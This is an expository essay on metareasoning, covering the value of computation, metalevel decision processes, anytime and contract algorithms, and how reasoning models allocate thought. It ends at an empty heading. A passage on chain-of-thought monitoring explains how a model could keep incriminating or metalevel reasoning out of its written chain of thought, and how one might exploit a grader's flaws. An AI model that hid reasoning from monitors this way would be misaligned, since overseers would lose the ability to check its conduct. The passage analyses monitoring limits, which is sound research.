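# How capable agents choose what to think about and whether that choice can be steered

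## What it means for an agent to choose its thoughts

Metareasoning is reasoning about which thinking to do. The term covers any process that determines which questions an agent considers, how long it spends on each, and when it stops thinking and acts. An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, a chess program, or an AI system working through a list of tasks. For all of these agents, thinking takes time, and time spent on one question can't be spent on another.

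A chess player with ten minutes left and about twenty moves to make has to choose which move to examine, such as a knight sacrifice or a quiet pawn move. She also has to decide whether it deserves thirty seconds or four minutes, and when to stop thinking and move. She can get one of these choices right and the others wrong. For example, she might ration her time well but spend it all on a sacrifice that never had a chance, or find the right line but abandon it one move too early.

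Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, put language models in much the same situation. They gave the models exams of five, ten or twenty mathematics questions, with a point value beside each question and a single limit on the amount of working for the whole exam. The models could skip questions, reorder them or come back to them. They mostly worked from top to bottom, with little regard for the points, and on the longer exams they never reached many of the later questions.

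How much an agent thinks and what it thinks about are separate matters, though easily confused. Hay's *Principles of Metalevel Control* distinguishes the question of which computations will best inform a decision from the question of how long an agent should think before acting. A computation here is one step of thinking, treated as an action that uses time or resources and changes what the agent believes. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by only 3.5 to 2.5, although it evaluated 200 million positions per second and he evaluated about three, according to figures cited in *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2018). The two rates are not quite comparable, since a grandmaster's glance at a position draws on years of learned patterns, but Kasparov could hardly have kept the match so close without looking at the right positions.

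### Object level and metalevel

Researchers describe this with two levels. The object level is thinking and acting on the problem itself, such as working out what happens after the knight takes the pawn and then moving the knight. The metalevel is deciding which of that thinking to do. Usage varies slightly between papers. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) uses "object-level decision" only for the choice of an action in the real world, while *Metareasoning* (Cox and Raja, 2008) puts physical action on a separate "ground level", with reasoning above it and metareasoning above that. *Metareasoning* also splits the metalevel into monitoring, which gathers information about how the reasoning is going, and control, which changes its course.

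What is worth thinking about can differ a good deal from what is worth doing. Our chess player may have good reason to examine a queen sacrifice that will almost certainly turn out badly, because examining it takes only a few seconds, while playing it would lose her the queen. Hay and colleagues found that the methods that steered Go programs at the time confused the two. Those methods came from the mathematics of slot machines, where every trial is a bet that can lose real money, so they tended to avoid options that looked poor. They also had no rule for stopping, because the gambler in those models plays forever, but a program that simulates moves has to decide when to stop and play one.

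Callaway and colleagues use an example with higher stakes, in which an emergency manager must decide which cities to evacuate as a tornado approaches. She can run simulations that each give a noisy estimate of the damage to one city, but she doesn't have time to run as many as she would like. Evacuating a city is an object-level action, while choosing which city to simulate next is a metalevel action that can determine which cities she evacuates.

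None of this requires a conscious choice. The classical game-playing programs that Hay and colleagues describe searched in a fixed order to a fixed depth, so the programmer had made the metalevel choice in advance for every position. Callaway and colleagues draw on psychology for an account in which people learn from experience to use the features of a task and their current beliefs to predict which mental operations will be useful, much as they learn which physical actions are useful. A chess player who "just sees" that the kingside needs attention is probably drawing on this kind of learning.

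Some systems do choose their thoughts explicitly. *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, Eric Horvitz's dissertation, describes a program named Protos that tracked its own progress on a problem to find the best time to stop and act. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) presents a recent version of the idea, an AI agent that chooses what work to do next as a separate step. Across four benchmarks and three leading models, that agent beat every agent it was compared with at the main budget settings, and it often kept improving with a larger budget where the others levelled off.

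Russell and Subramanian (1995), however, point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that metalevel computations, which choose what to think about, also take time, and that finding the best way to think about a problem is often harder than solving it. A player who used her ten minutes to work out the ideal use of ten minutes would lose on time. They propose looking for the best program instead of the best deliberation in each decision. The best program does as well as possible, on the hardware it has, over the whole range of situations it will face. It may put a little effort into choosing its thoughts, or none.

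Most of a capable agent's metareasoning may be implicit, in habits that its designer or training instilled. If so, asking the agent why it attended to one thing and ignored another may reveal little, because it may never have considered the question.

### How a reasoning model works

Much of the recent evidence comes from reasoning models, which are language models further trained to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. It writes text one token at a time, where a token is about the size of a short word or part of one. At each step, the text so far passes through the network's layers, which compute numbers called activations. These yield a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

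*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is an unusually open account of how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models. The developers took an ordinary language model and applied reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, receives a score for each attempt, and is adjusted to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. A template required the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, to write out its reasoning before giving a final answer. Simple rules rewarded it for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning between the proper markers, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. The developers did not use a second neural network as the grader, partly because the model might have learned to exploit the grader's flaws.

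The model then spent steadily more time thinking as training went on. It also began to revisit its own steps and try alternative approaches, though the developers had programmed neither habit. It had therefore learned a metalevel policy, in the sense above, for how long to keep thinking and when to go back, from rewards that did not specify either.

Those rewards also did not depend on what the reasoning was about, so any reasoning that ended in the right answer, in the right format, received the full reward. For the finished DeepSeek-R1, however, the developers first trained the model on examples of written reasoning, then added a reward during reinforcement learning for keeping to one language. Developers can therefore train the chain of thought directly, but whether they should is harder to answer, because the model might learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing how it arrives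 at its answers.

Users can adjust a model's reasoning effort, the amount of reasoning it does on a task. OpenAI's guide for developers lists settings that range from "none" to "max", depending on the model, and gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Within a setting, the model still uses fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes a similar arrangement for the Claude models, which determine on each request whether to think and how much. The effort setting is "soft guidance", and the only hard limit is a cap on total output, which includes both the reasoning and the answer. Users can also ask in plain words for more or less thought.

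All of these controls affect how much a model reasons. A customer who changes the setting from "medium" to "high" gets more reasoning but no control over what the model reasons about. The customer may not be able to read the reasoning either. OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens but does not show the raw text, and Anthropic's customers receive a summary or nothing, depending on the display setting. An outsider can therefore know exactly how many tokens a model used on a task but very little about what they contained.

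Even the full chain of thought need not contain all of a model's reasoning. A model can complete a short calculation in its activations and write down only the result. But the network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can follow one another before it produces the next token. To go further, the model has to write something down and read it back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes the written text as a kind of working memory, which present-day models must use once a task is hard enough. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) supports this with experiments in which models struggled to discover multi-step plans without writing anything. It concludes that deep reasoning requires writing, whereas others had worried that the writing might be only a habit that training could remove.

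That helps anyone who wants to monitor an agent by reading its reasoning, though only to a degree. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* itself warns that only some of the reasoning has to appear in the text, so the text could look harmless while the incriminating part is left out. The choice of what to think about could also be missing. Working out a long plan takes many steps in sequence, but deciding not to look into something may take only one or two, which fit within the activations. An agent could therefore make that metalevel choice without writing it down, even when all of its object-level work is written out.

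### Where the idea came from

The economist Herbert Simon coined the term "bounded rationality" in 1957 for a theory of choice suited to creatures with limited information and limited ability to calculate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts his example of chess, where playing perfectly by exhaustive calculation would require evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Simon proposed that people "satisfice", meaning that they stop searching once they find an option that meets a threshold. The statistician I. J. Good had already observed in 1952 that the rules of rational behavior take time and effort to follow. He later called it "type II" rationality to maximize expected utility while accounting for the time and effort of deliberating, and in 1968 he suggested using that principle to control a chess program's search.

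Horvitz, in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), applied the argument to medical software, where a rough answer in time can help a doctor more than a complete analysis that arrives late. Over the next few years, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the formulation that most later work uses. They treated each computation as an action with a predictable kind of result, worth doing when the expected improvement in the eventual decision outweighs the resources it uses. They tested this approach on the board game Othello.

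### What is at stake, and what could count as evidence

For most of that history, the aim was to get better decisions from the same machine. AI systems that act on their own for long stretches raise two other questions. The first is whether what an agent thinks about, and for how long, shapes its goals and conduct. An agent cannot act on a consideration it never reaches, and a system that keeps returning to the possible exceptions to a rule might end up treating the rule differently from one that never does. The second is whether an overseer (a developer, a user or a monitoring program) can observe or direct this thinking. The answer to each question may differ between the amount of thinking and its content. An overseer can measure the amount exactly by counting tokens, but their knowledge of the content depends on how well the written reasoning reveals what the model is doing, a property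 researchers call monitorability.

Theory can show what an ideal agent would do under stated conditions. This provides a standard for measuring real agents, but doesn't show that any of them come close to it. The standard also depends on the conditions. Hay and colleagues, for instance, assume that every computation carries the same fixed penalty, which they call a simplification.

In experiments with people, researchers can set time limits and payoffs, track eye movements, and test whether changing how someone plans also changes what they choose, but they still have to infer what the person is thinking. The findings also may not apply to machines. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) contrasts people, who may give up quickly on a problem they expect to fail, with models, which can write at great length on attempts that fail anyway. A person and a model could expect the same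 gain from one more step and still value that step differently, because the person has to weigh the time and effort of continuing.

Experiments on models allow a kind of control that psychologists don't have with people. Fan and colleagues could give the same model the same questions, change only their order or points, and count the tokens. But they had to use question labels to judge which question each stretch of text belonged to, a method they describe as an approximation. Analyzing the text also can't recover reasoning that the model never wrote. Results become outdated quickly because each one concerns particular models with particular training.

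Records of systems in ordinary use have the advantage of involving real tasks and real consequences. A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a behavior occurs, but it is weak evidence of how often it occurs or what caused it. There is usually no matched case in which the model thought about something else, and the company that holds the raw reasoning generally decides which cases outsiders can read.

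## Calculating the value of a computation

Suppose an agent has to choose between two options. Option A is worth 10. Option B is equally likely to be worth 4 or 14, so it averages 9, and an agent that chose immediately would take A. The agent can also work out what B is worth before choosing, but doing so subtracts 1 from its result. If it finds that B is worth 14, it switches to B; otherwise it stays with A. Thinking raises the expected value of its choice from 10 to 12, for a net gain of 1 after the subtraction.

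Now suppose B is worth either 8 or 10. The agent could still find out which, but neither answer would let it do better than taking A. The computation therefore has no benefit, and running it leaves the agent 1 worse off.

The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's decision, minus the value of the time and other resources the computation uses. An uncertain question is therefore worth thinking about only if the answer could change what the agent does.

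Computation can have drawbacks besides the time it takes. Horvitz, writing about medical expert systems, counted both the delay while a doctor waits for a recommendation and the doctor's inability to follow the reasons behind it. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald took the value of an action and subtracted a penalty that depends only on how long the agent thought first, according to *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), which summarizes their book. That works if the options stay the same while the agent thinks. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) describes a case where they change, in which a space probe has to plan its landing on a comet before the comet moves out of range.

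### Thinking as a series of choices

Most thinking takes many steps, and which step is worth taking next depends on how the earlier ones came out. Researchers model this as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of choices. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action, which brings a reward or a cost and leads to a new state with some probability. In an ordinary decision process the states are situations in the world, such as positions on a chessboard. In a metalevel decision process the states are the agent's own beliefs, and the actions are computations. The version that Callaway and colleagues use has these parts:

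- $b$ is a belief state, meaning the probabilities that the agent currently assigns to everything that matters for its decision. In the first belief state above, B is worth 4 or 14 with equal chance.
- $c$ is a computation, and $\text{cost}(c)$ is what it costs.
- $\bot$ is the choice to stop thinking and act.
- $T(b, c, b')$ is the probability that computation $c$ changes the belief state from $b$ to $b'$.
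- $r(b, \bot)$ is the reward for stopping at $b$, which is the expected worth of whichever option looks best under those beliefs.

Only stopping brings a reward, and each computation before that simply incurs its cost. Let $V(b)$ stand for the most the agent can expect from $b$ onward, with later costs included, if it makes the best choice at every step:

$$V(b) = \max\Big\{\, r(b,\bot),\ \max_c \Big[\sum_{b'} T(b,c,b')\,V(b') - \text{cost}(c)\Big] \Big\}$$

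The first term is what the agent gets by stopping now. The second is what it gets from the best available computation, averaged over the belief states that might result. The value of a computation is the difference between doing it and stopping:

$$\text{VOC}(c,b) = \sum_{b'} T(b,c,b')\,V(b') - \text{cost}(c) - r(b,\bot)$$

An ideal agent performs the computation with the highest value and stops when no computation has a value above zero. In the opening example, $r(b,\bot)$ is 10. The only computation leads with equal probability to a belief state worth 14 or one worth 10, so its value is 12 − 1 − 10 = 1.

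Hay and colleagues proved that the average number of computations such an agent performs is at most the value of perfect information divided by the amount each computation subtracts from its payoff. The value of perfect information is the gain from learning everything relevant without having to compute it. In the opening example this value is 2, so if the agent had to work B out in small steps that each subtracted 0.1, it would take at most 20 steps on average.

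A single run can last much longer, though. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and the other succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time. Each simulated success of the second option doubles the odds that it is the better one, and each failure halves them. If successes and failures keep canceling out, the agent keeps returning to even odds. As long as each simulation takes little enough compute, the agent should then keep simulating, however many simulations it has already run.

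In a result from the same paper, adding an option changes which question the agent should think about first. Suppose option 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and option 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75, each with equal chance, and finding out either value subtracts 0.2 from what the agent ends up with. If these are the only options, the agent should look into option 1, because it would take option 2 by default and only learning that option 1 is worth 1.5 could change that choice. If there is also a third option worth exactly 1, the agent should look into option 2 first, because it can take the third option if option 2 turns out to be worth 0.25. The better question to think about changes even though neither question does, so an agent can't give each question a fixed score for how much it deserves attention and work down the list.

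### Looking only one step ahead

The difficult part of the formula is $V(b')$, because it depends on all the thinking that might come later. A common shortcut is to assume that the next computation will be the last. The agent then replaces $V(b')$ with the reward for stopping straight afterward:

$$\text{VOC}_1(c,b) = \sum_{b'} T(b,c,b')\,r(b',\bot) - \text{cost}(c) - r(b,\bot)$$

Researchers call this estimate myopic. It is correct in the opening example, where there is only one thing to find out, but it fails when two findings are useful only in combination.

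Suppose A is still worth 10, but B is the sum of two parts, each worth 0 or 6 with equal chance. Checking a part costs 0.1. If the first check reveals a 6, B's expected worth rises to 9, still less than A. If it reveals a 0, B's expected worth falls to 3. Neither result would change the choice, so the myopic value of the check is −0.1, and an agent that relies on myopic value takes A without checking either part.

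Yet there is a one in four chance that B is worth 12. The best plan is to check the first part, and to check the second only if the first is 6. A quarter of the time the agent finds the 12 and gains 2, which comes to 0.5 on average. It always pays 0.1 for the first check and half the time pays another 0.1 for the second, or 0.15 on average. The plan nets 0.35. (Checking both parts every time would net 0.30.)

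The myopic estimate fails in the same way in the tornado problem, where an emergency manager picks which cities to simulate before deciding which to evacuate. Callaway and colleagues set a penalty of 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate a badly hit one, so evacuation makes sense when the chance of serious damage is above 5%. The manager starts at 10% for every city and, without simulations, would evacuate them all. One reassuring simulation lowers a city's chance to exactly 5%, where both choices are equally good. A second lowers it to about 3.3%, where not evacuating is better. The first simulation of any city therefore has a myopic value of zero, although two together have an expected benefit of nearly 0.3.

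Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the myopic rule favors thinking further, the ideal policy does too, so an agent that follows the rule may stop too early but never too late. The rule is exactly right when each computation helps less than the one before. A myopic agent deals well enough with questions that a single step can settle, but it neglects those that need several steps before the answer matters, such as whether a chess sacrifice gains an advantage five moves later.

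One remedy is the "blinkered" policy of Hay and colleagues, which considers any number of further computations, provided they all concern the same option. In the two-part example it would find the best plan, since both checks concern B. In the same paper, the researchers applied a related estimate to the board game Go. They modified a strong Go program to choose which moves to simulate based on an upper limit on the value of simulating each one many more times. The program also stopped early when no simulation seemed worthwhile and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a small board, with 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against the standard version.

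### The cost of choosing well

To get the exact answer, an agent would have to calculate $V$ for every belief state it might reach, and there are usually far too many. In one test, Callaway and colleagues used a branching tree of positions. Each position had a hidden reward of 1 or −1, which the agent could reveal by giving up some of its total reward. A tree with 15 positions has about 14 million possible belief states, since each reward can be hidden, 1 or −1. Adding one more level of branches gives 31 positions and about 600 trillion belief states. The researchers calculated the ideal policy for the smaller tree but gave up on the larger one.

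Better algorithms probably can't remove the difficulty altogether. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* describes a newspaper company that has a few hours overnight to improve its delivery routes in three cities. With five hours, the company should spend three on the first city and two on the second. With six, it should spend all of them on the third, so one extra hour completely changes which cities it should work on.

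They proved that finding the best division is NP-complete in general, even if the company knows in advance exactly how much each hour will save. This means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They also considered an agent that must choose one of several options and can test some of them first. Choosing the first test is at least as hard, even if each option can be tested only once and can only be worth −1, 0 or 1.

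Lin raises a more basic objection. For a broad class of planning problems, Lin proved that finding the best way to divide time between planning and acting is at most polynomially harder than solving the planning problem itself with a given program. But the agent was trying to avoid doing all of that work. Finding the best division may require running the planning program to the end, by which time the agent already has its answer. Metareasoning also takes time, so the agent has to decide how much time to give it. That is a third problem, which takes more computation than the second and leads to a fourth, in what Lin describes as an infinite regress.

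Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, concludes that perfect metareasoning will often do worse than none, but that a modest amount can beat both. Sezener compares this with training a neural network, where Newton's method calculates an excellent adjustment at each step but takes so long that many quick, rough adjustments usually get further in the same time.

The usual reply to the regress is that an agent doesn't have to solve the metalevel problem at the moment of decision. The programs that Russell and Subramanian propose looking for follow a policy fixed in advance, so no higher level has to deliberate about it while they run.

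I find this reply convincing as an answer to the regress, but it has a price.

A designer, evolution or a training process still has to find the policy, and the effort is worthwhile only if the agent later faces many similar problems. In an unfamiliar situation, the agent can only choose its thoughts using a policy that suited other situations.

### Learning the policy in advance

Callaway and colleagues put this reply into practice with a method they call Bayesian metalevel policy search. It relies on the fact that the benefit of a computation, before costs, lies between two quantities that are easier to calculate. The lower one is the myopic value of information, $\text{VOI}_1$, which is the gain if the agent stops right after the computation. The upper one is the value of perfect information, $\text{VPI}$. Because that upper limit can be much too generous, the researchers added a third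 quantity, $\text{VPI}_{\text{sub}}$, the gain from knowing everything about the computation's own subject, such as one city in the tornado problem. The estimate is a weighted mixture:

$$\widehat{\text{VOC}}(c,b) = w_1\,\text{VOI}_1 + w_2\,\text{VPI} + w_3\,\text{VPI}_{\text{sub}} - w_4\,\text{cost}(c)$$

The first three weights add up to 1. The fourth is at least 1, because starting on a question may lead to further computations.

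The two-part example shows why the mixture helps. Suppose $\text{VOI}_1$ and $\text{VPI}$ each get half the weight, and $w_4$ is 1. Before any check, $\text{VOI}_1$ is 0 and $\text{VPI}$ is 0.5, so the estimate for the first check is 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15 and the agent goes ahead. If it finds a 6, the estimate for the second check is 0.9 and it continues. If it finds a 0, both quantities drop to zero and it stops. The agent therefore follows the best plan without calculating $V$.

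The method finds good weights by adjusting them over thousands of simulated problems to maximize net reward. In the first test, the agent had to predict a yes-or-no outcome and could first gather up to 29 pieces of evidence, each of which carried a penalty subtracted from its reward. The learned policy came within about 5% of the ideal at every penalty level and did 20% better than the myopic rule on average. The myopic estimate matched the true value exactly when the penalty was large, while the value of perfect information mattered more when the penalty was small.

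Two further tests required the agent to choose what to think about as well as when to stop. In one it had to choose among two to five options, and in the other it had to plan a path through a branching tree. The scores below are average rewards minus the penalty for thinking, and the planning scores are per step of the path.

| How the agent chose its computations | Choosing an option | Planning a path |
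|---|---|---|
| Ideal policy | 0.660 | Too costly to calculate for larger trees |
| Bayesian metalevel policy search | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Blinkered policy (extended for planning) | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Myopic rule | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| General-purpose deep reinforcement learning | 0.58 | Not tested |
| Thinking as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The researchers then checked whether the method was worth its running time. In the tornado problem, the manager had 24 hours, and each simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Choosing the next simulation took a few milliseconds. Even when the researchers allowed several seconds per choice, the manager had time for at most one fewer simulation, and she made better evacuation decisions than if she had spread her simulations evenly over the cities.

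These problems are small, and the agent knew exactly how each computation could change its beliefs. Real agents rarely know that about their own thinking. The time needed to calculate the value of perfect information exactly also grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. Even so, researchers have used the formula well beyond such problems. Psychologists have compared it with how people plan, and AI researchers have used it to train language models.

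### Allowing for later thought

An agent making a plan can often think again before it carries out the later steps. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, use two rooms to show why this matters. One room has two boxes and the other has five, and each box contains an unknown amount of money. You choose a room and then take the money from one box in it. If you must pick the box blindly, the rooms are equally good. If you can look inside all the boxes once you are in the room, the room with five is better.

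Suppose each box holds either 0 or 10 dollars, with equal chance. Choosing a box blindly is worth an average of 5 dollars in either room. If the agent can look inside all the boxes before choosing, the room with two boxes is worth 7.50 dollars, because both boxes are empty only one time in four. The room with five boxes is worth about 9.69 dollars.

Sezener and Dayan call the first kind of figure the static value of an action and the second its dynamic value. Where each action has a certain result, and $Z$ is the uncertain worth of an outcome the action could lead to, the two are:

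$$\text{static} = \max \mathbb{E}[Z] \qquad\qquad \text{dynamic} = \mathbb{E}[\max Z]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what the agent doesn't yet know, and $\max$ selects the best outcome the agent can reach. The static value assumes the agent does no further thinking after the action, and the dynamic value assumes it will resolve all its uncertainty before it chooses again. If the agent will do some more thinking, the true value of the action lies between the two.

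The agent can then measure a computation's value by how much it raises the static or dynamic value of the best action. Sezener and Dayan tested both measures on a small form of peg solitaire, a board game in which the player tries to remove as many pegs as possible. The static measure did best of all the methods they compared when there were few simulations, and the dynamic measure tied for best when there were many. Both measures take a lot of calculation, so they are worth using only if each simulation does too.

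How much time an agent has left can therefore affect what it should think about. Sezener gives the example of a chess player who ignores a complicated move because she doesn't have time to work through it. If she had another half hour, the same move might deserve most of her attention.

### Uncertainty about what already follows

All of these calculations treat the result of a thought like the result of an experiment, assigning a probability to each possible outcome. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this when the answer already follows from what the agent knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic. The laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian reasoner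 must be as sure of that digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

Such a reasoner would already know every consequence of its beliefs, including the best move in any chess position, so the value of every computation would be zero or less. The theory is useful only for agents that fall short of this ideal, but its rules for handling probabilities come from that ideal.

I. J. Good responded by allowing "dynamic" probabilities, which can change through thinking alone. Liu lists them among the assumptions behind Russell and Wefald's theory. The idea of dynamic probabilities describes how a chess player changes her mind when she looks further ahead, but it doesn't specify which probabilities she should have before she looks.

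Garrabrant and colleagues offer a partial answer. They treat an agent's probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a mathematical statement pays one dollar if the statement is true. The agent is a "logical inductor" if no trader who uses a reasonably fast strategy and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits at those prices. They built an algorithm that meets this condition. If the late digits of π are hard to predict, the algorithm learns to give each digit a probability of about 10%. It also learns many patterns among mathematical statements long before it could prove the individual statements.

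However, this doesn't provide the missing foundation for choosing computations. The algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, its guarantees apply only in the long run, and it does not, in the researchers' words, "think about what to think about". In practice, designers assume probabilities for the results of thinking, and the values an agent calculates are only as good as those assumptions. Sezener and Dayan, for example, treat simulations as independent samples from a fixed distribution, although they note that the distribution shifts as the search goes on.

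### When free information hurts

If thinking used no time or other resources, it might seem that an agent should always do more of it. Good proved a theorem to this effect in 1967, but for observations rather than thinking. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces its history. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in a note that went unpublished for decades, and the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

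Suppose the agent doesn't know which of the hypotheses $H_1, H_2, \ldots$ is true. Let $u_{ij}$ be the worth of act $j$ if $H_i$ is true, and let $E_1, E_2, \ldots$ be the possible results of a free observation. Good's theorem is the inequality

$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij} \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

where $P(H_i)$ is the probability of a hypothesis and $P(E_k \mid H_i)$ is the probability of a result if that hypothesis is true. On the left, the agent sees the result and picks the best act for it. On the right, it picks one act for all results. Choosing separately for each result can't do worse, since the agent could always pick the same act every time. In the opening example, the left side is 12 and the right side is 10. The two sides are equal when one act is best whatever the result, as when B is worth 8 or 10.

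The same proof covers a free computation if the agent has consistent probabilities for what the computation will reveal. But the theorem can fail without its other conditions, one of which is that the agent's probabilities are exact numbers. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem doesn't carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible rules for how such agents should decide. An agent has imprecise beliefs if, for example, it puts the chance of rain somewhere between 20% and 60%.

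Another condition is that investigating a fact doesn't change it. This can fail when other agents predict the agent's thinking. Suppose two agents have to divide ten dollars. Each names an amount, and if the two amounts add up to more than ten, neither gets anything. The first agent plans to ask for five. If the second agent predicts that she will do so without considering what it might demand, its best choice is also five. But if it predicts that she will first work out its demand and then make the best reply, it can commit to demanding eight, because she will discover this and ask for two. She then gets three dollars less than she would have without the computation, even though the computation itself was free.

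In Good's inequality, $P(H_i)$ no longer has the same value on both sides, because the other agent's demand depends on whether she thinks about it. Daniel Kokotajlo described the wider problem in 2019 and called it "commitment races". If agents can gain by committing before they learn what others will do, each has a reason to commit early, before it has thought much. But if two agents both commit to demanding eight dollars, they both get nothing.

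This argument holds only if the second agent can predict the first one's thinking fairly accurately and the first agent can't stop herself from giving in. Such prediction is difficult for people but may be easier for programs that can read each other's code. If the first agent could learn of the demand for eight and still insist on five, and the second agent could predict this, it would gain nothing by demanding eight, and she could safely think about its plans.

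The metalevel decision process leaves out this possibility because it models a computation as affecting only the agent's own beliefs and resources. That assumption also fails when someone reads an agent's reasoning and responds to it. The agent may then have a reason to avoid a line of thought that would otherwise have no drawback.

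## Anytime algorithms and the decision to stop

To calculate the value of a computation, an agent has to know what each step of thinking might reveal. Designers often know how good a program's answer tends to be after one second, ten seconds or a minute. This simpler information can be enough to decide when the program should stop.

Some programs produce no useful answer until they finish. *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001) gives the example of MYCIN, an early program that advised doctors on infectious diseases. If identifying an infection took 48 hours, MYCIN couldn't reach a decision before then, although doctors often have to act on early signs. An anytime algorithm returns an answer whenever someone interrupts it, and its answers improve the longer it runs.

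*An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) introduced the term "anytime algorithm." It describes a robot that must classify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end of the belt. A partition hides part of the belt, so the robot can't tell when the next object will appear. The longer it analyzes an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly. But the belt may speed up, or several objects may arrive together, so the robot needs a method that can produce a classification however much time it has.

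### Performance profiles

A performance profile is a curve or table that gives the expected quality of a program's answer for each running time. Dean and Boddy consider several shapes. Some programs produce nothing until they finish, so their profile is flat and then jumps. Others improve at a steady rate, perhaps up to a limit. Many have diminishing returns, where each extra second helps less than the one before.

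To measure an anytime algorithm's performance profile, researchers run it on many sample problems and record the quality of its answer at regular intervals. *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) uses tables that give the probability of each quality level at each time, because an average can hide large differences between problems.

Quality can be hard to measure. The traveling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest tour of a set of cities. A tour of 250 miles may be the best possible for one set and very poor for another, where the best is 100. Researchers therefore often compare a tour's length with that of the shortest tour. They can compute the shortest tour for their sample problems, but a program still working on a new problem doesn't have that length to compare against.

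Profiles can also help an agent choose what to think about. Suppose one object will leave the robot's belt in four seconds and another in ten. The last six seconds can only go to the second object, so Dean and Boddy's method assigns those first. It then divides the first four seconds into small slices and gives each slice to the object whose classification would improve more, given the time already assigned to each. If the profiles have diminishing returns, this gives the best schedule to within the size of a slice. The profiles of Conitzer and Sandholm's newspaper company, whose best plan changed completely with one extra hour, did not have diminishing returns.

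The method assumes that the robot's decisions are independent and that making the schedule takes almost no time. Problems in which one procedure uses another's output need a different approach. Shlomo Zilberstein and Stuart Russell studied such problems in systems with separate parts for sensing and planning.

For example, suppose a robot has to interpret a camera image and then plan a route. It interprets the image correctly 50%, 80% or 90% of the time after one, two or three seconds. If the interpretation is correct, one, two or three seconds of planning give a safe route 60%, 80% or 85% of the time. With four seconds in total, the best split is two seconds for each, which gives a 64% chance of a safe route. With five, the robot should spend three on the image and two on the route, for a 72% chance. Repeating this calculation for every total time gives a performance profile for the two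 procedures together.

However, the combined procedure is no longer fully an anytime algorithm. If someone interrupts the robot two seconds into a four-second schedule, it will have interpreted the image but will have no route.

### Working to an unknown deadline

Researchers call a procedure like this a contract algorithm, because it needs to know its running time in advance and may have no answer until that time is up. An interruptible algorithm can give an answer at any moment. A language model that learns its token limit at the start can plan like a contract algorithm, but a model that might be cut off at any point can't. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues note in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (2002) that contract algorithms are often easier to design and maintain than interruptible ones.

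A simple way to make a contract algorithm interruptible is to run it for one second, then restart it with a limit of two seconds, then four and then eight, keeping the answer from the longest run that has finished. These runs end 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds after the start.

The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run ends. At 15 seconds, the eight-second run is about to finish, but the best available answer comes from the four-second run. An agent that had known the deadline could have used all 15 seconds for one run, which is 3.75 times as long. Just before 31 seconds the ratio is 31/8, or about 3.9. In general, if the latest finished run lasted $2^{n-1}$ seconds, the worst ratio is

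$$\frac{1+2+4+\cdots+2^n}{2^{n-1}} = \frac{2^{n+1}-1}{2^{n-1}} = 4-\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}$$

which gets closer and closer to 4. About half the time has gone into the unfinished run. About half of what remains went into earlier runs that the latest answer has replaced.

If each run is $r$ times as long as the one before, the worst ratio approaches $r^2/(r-1)$, which has its minimum of 4 when $r$ is 2 and rises to 4.5 when $r$ is 1.5 or 3. Bernstein and colleagues cite a 1999 proof by Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing that no schedule can beat 4 on a single processor. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) adds that, under very mild assumptions, only doubling schedules achieve a ratio of 4.

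*Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) explains the factor in terms of hardware. With a processor four times as fast, an agent that doesn't know its deadline can do as well as one that does. Extra processors reduce this factor. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the smallest possible factor with $m$ processors is $(m+1)^{(m+1)/m}/m$, which is about 2.6 for two processors and 1.4 for ten.

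The factor of four applies to time rather than quality. If a forty-second run gives only a slightly better answer than a ten-second run, not knowing the deadline does little harm. The calculation also assumes that each run starts from scratch. Some programs can reuse work from earlier runs, so they lose less.

### When to stop

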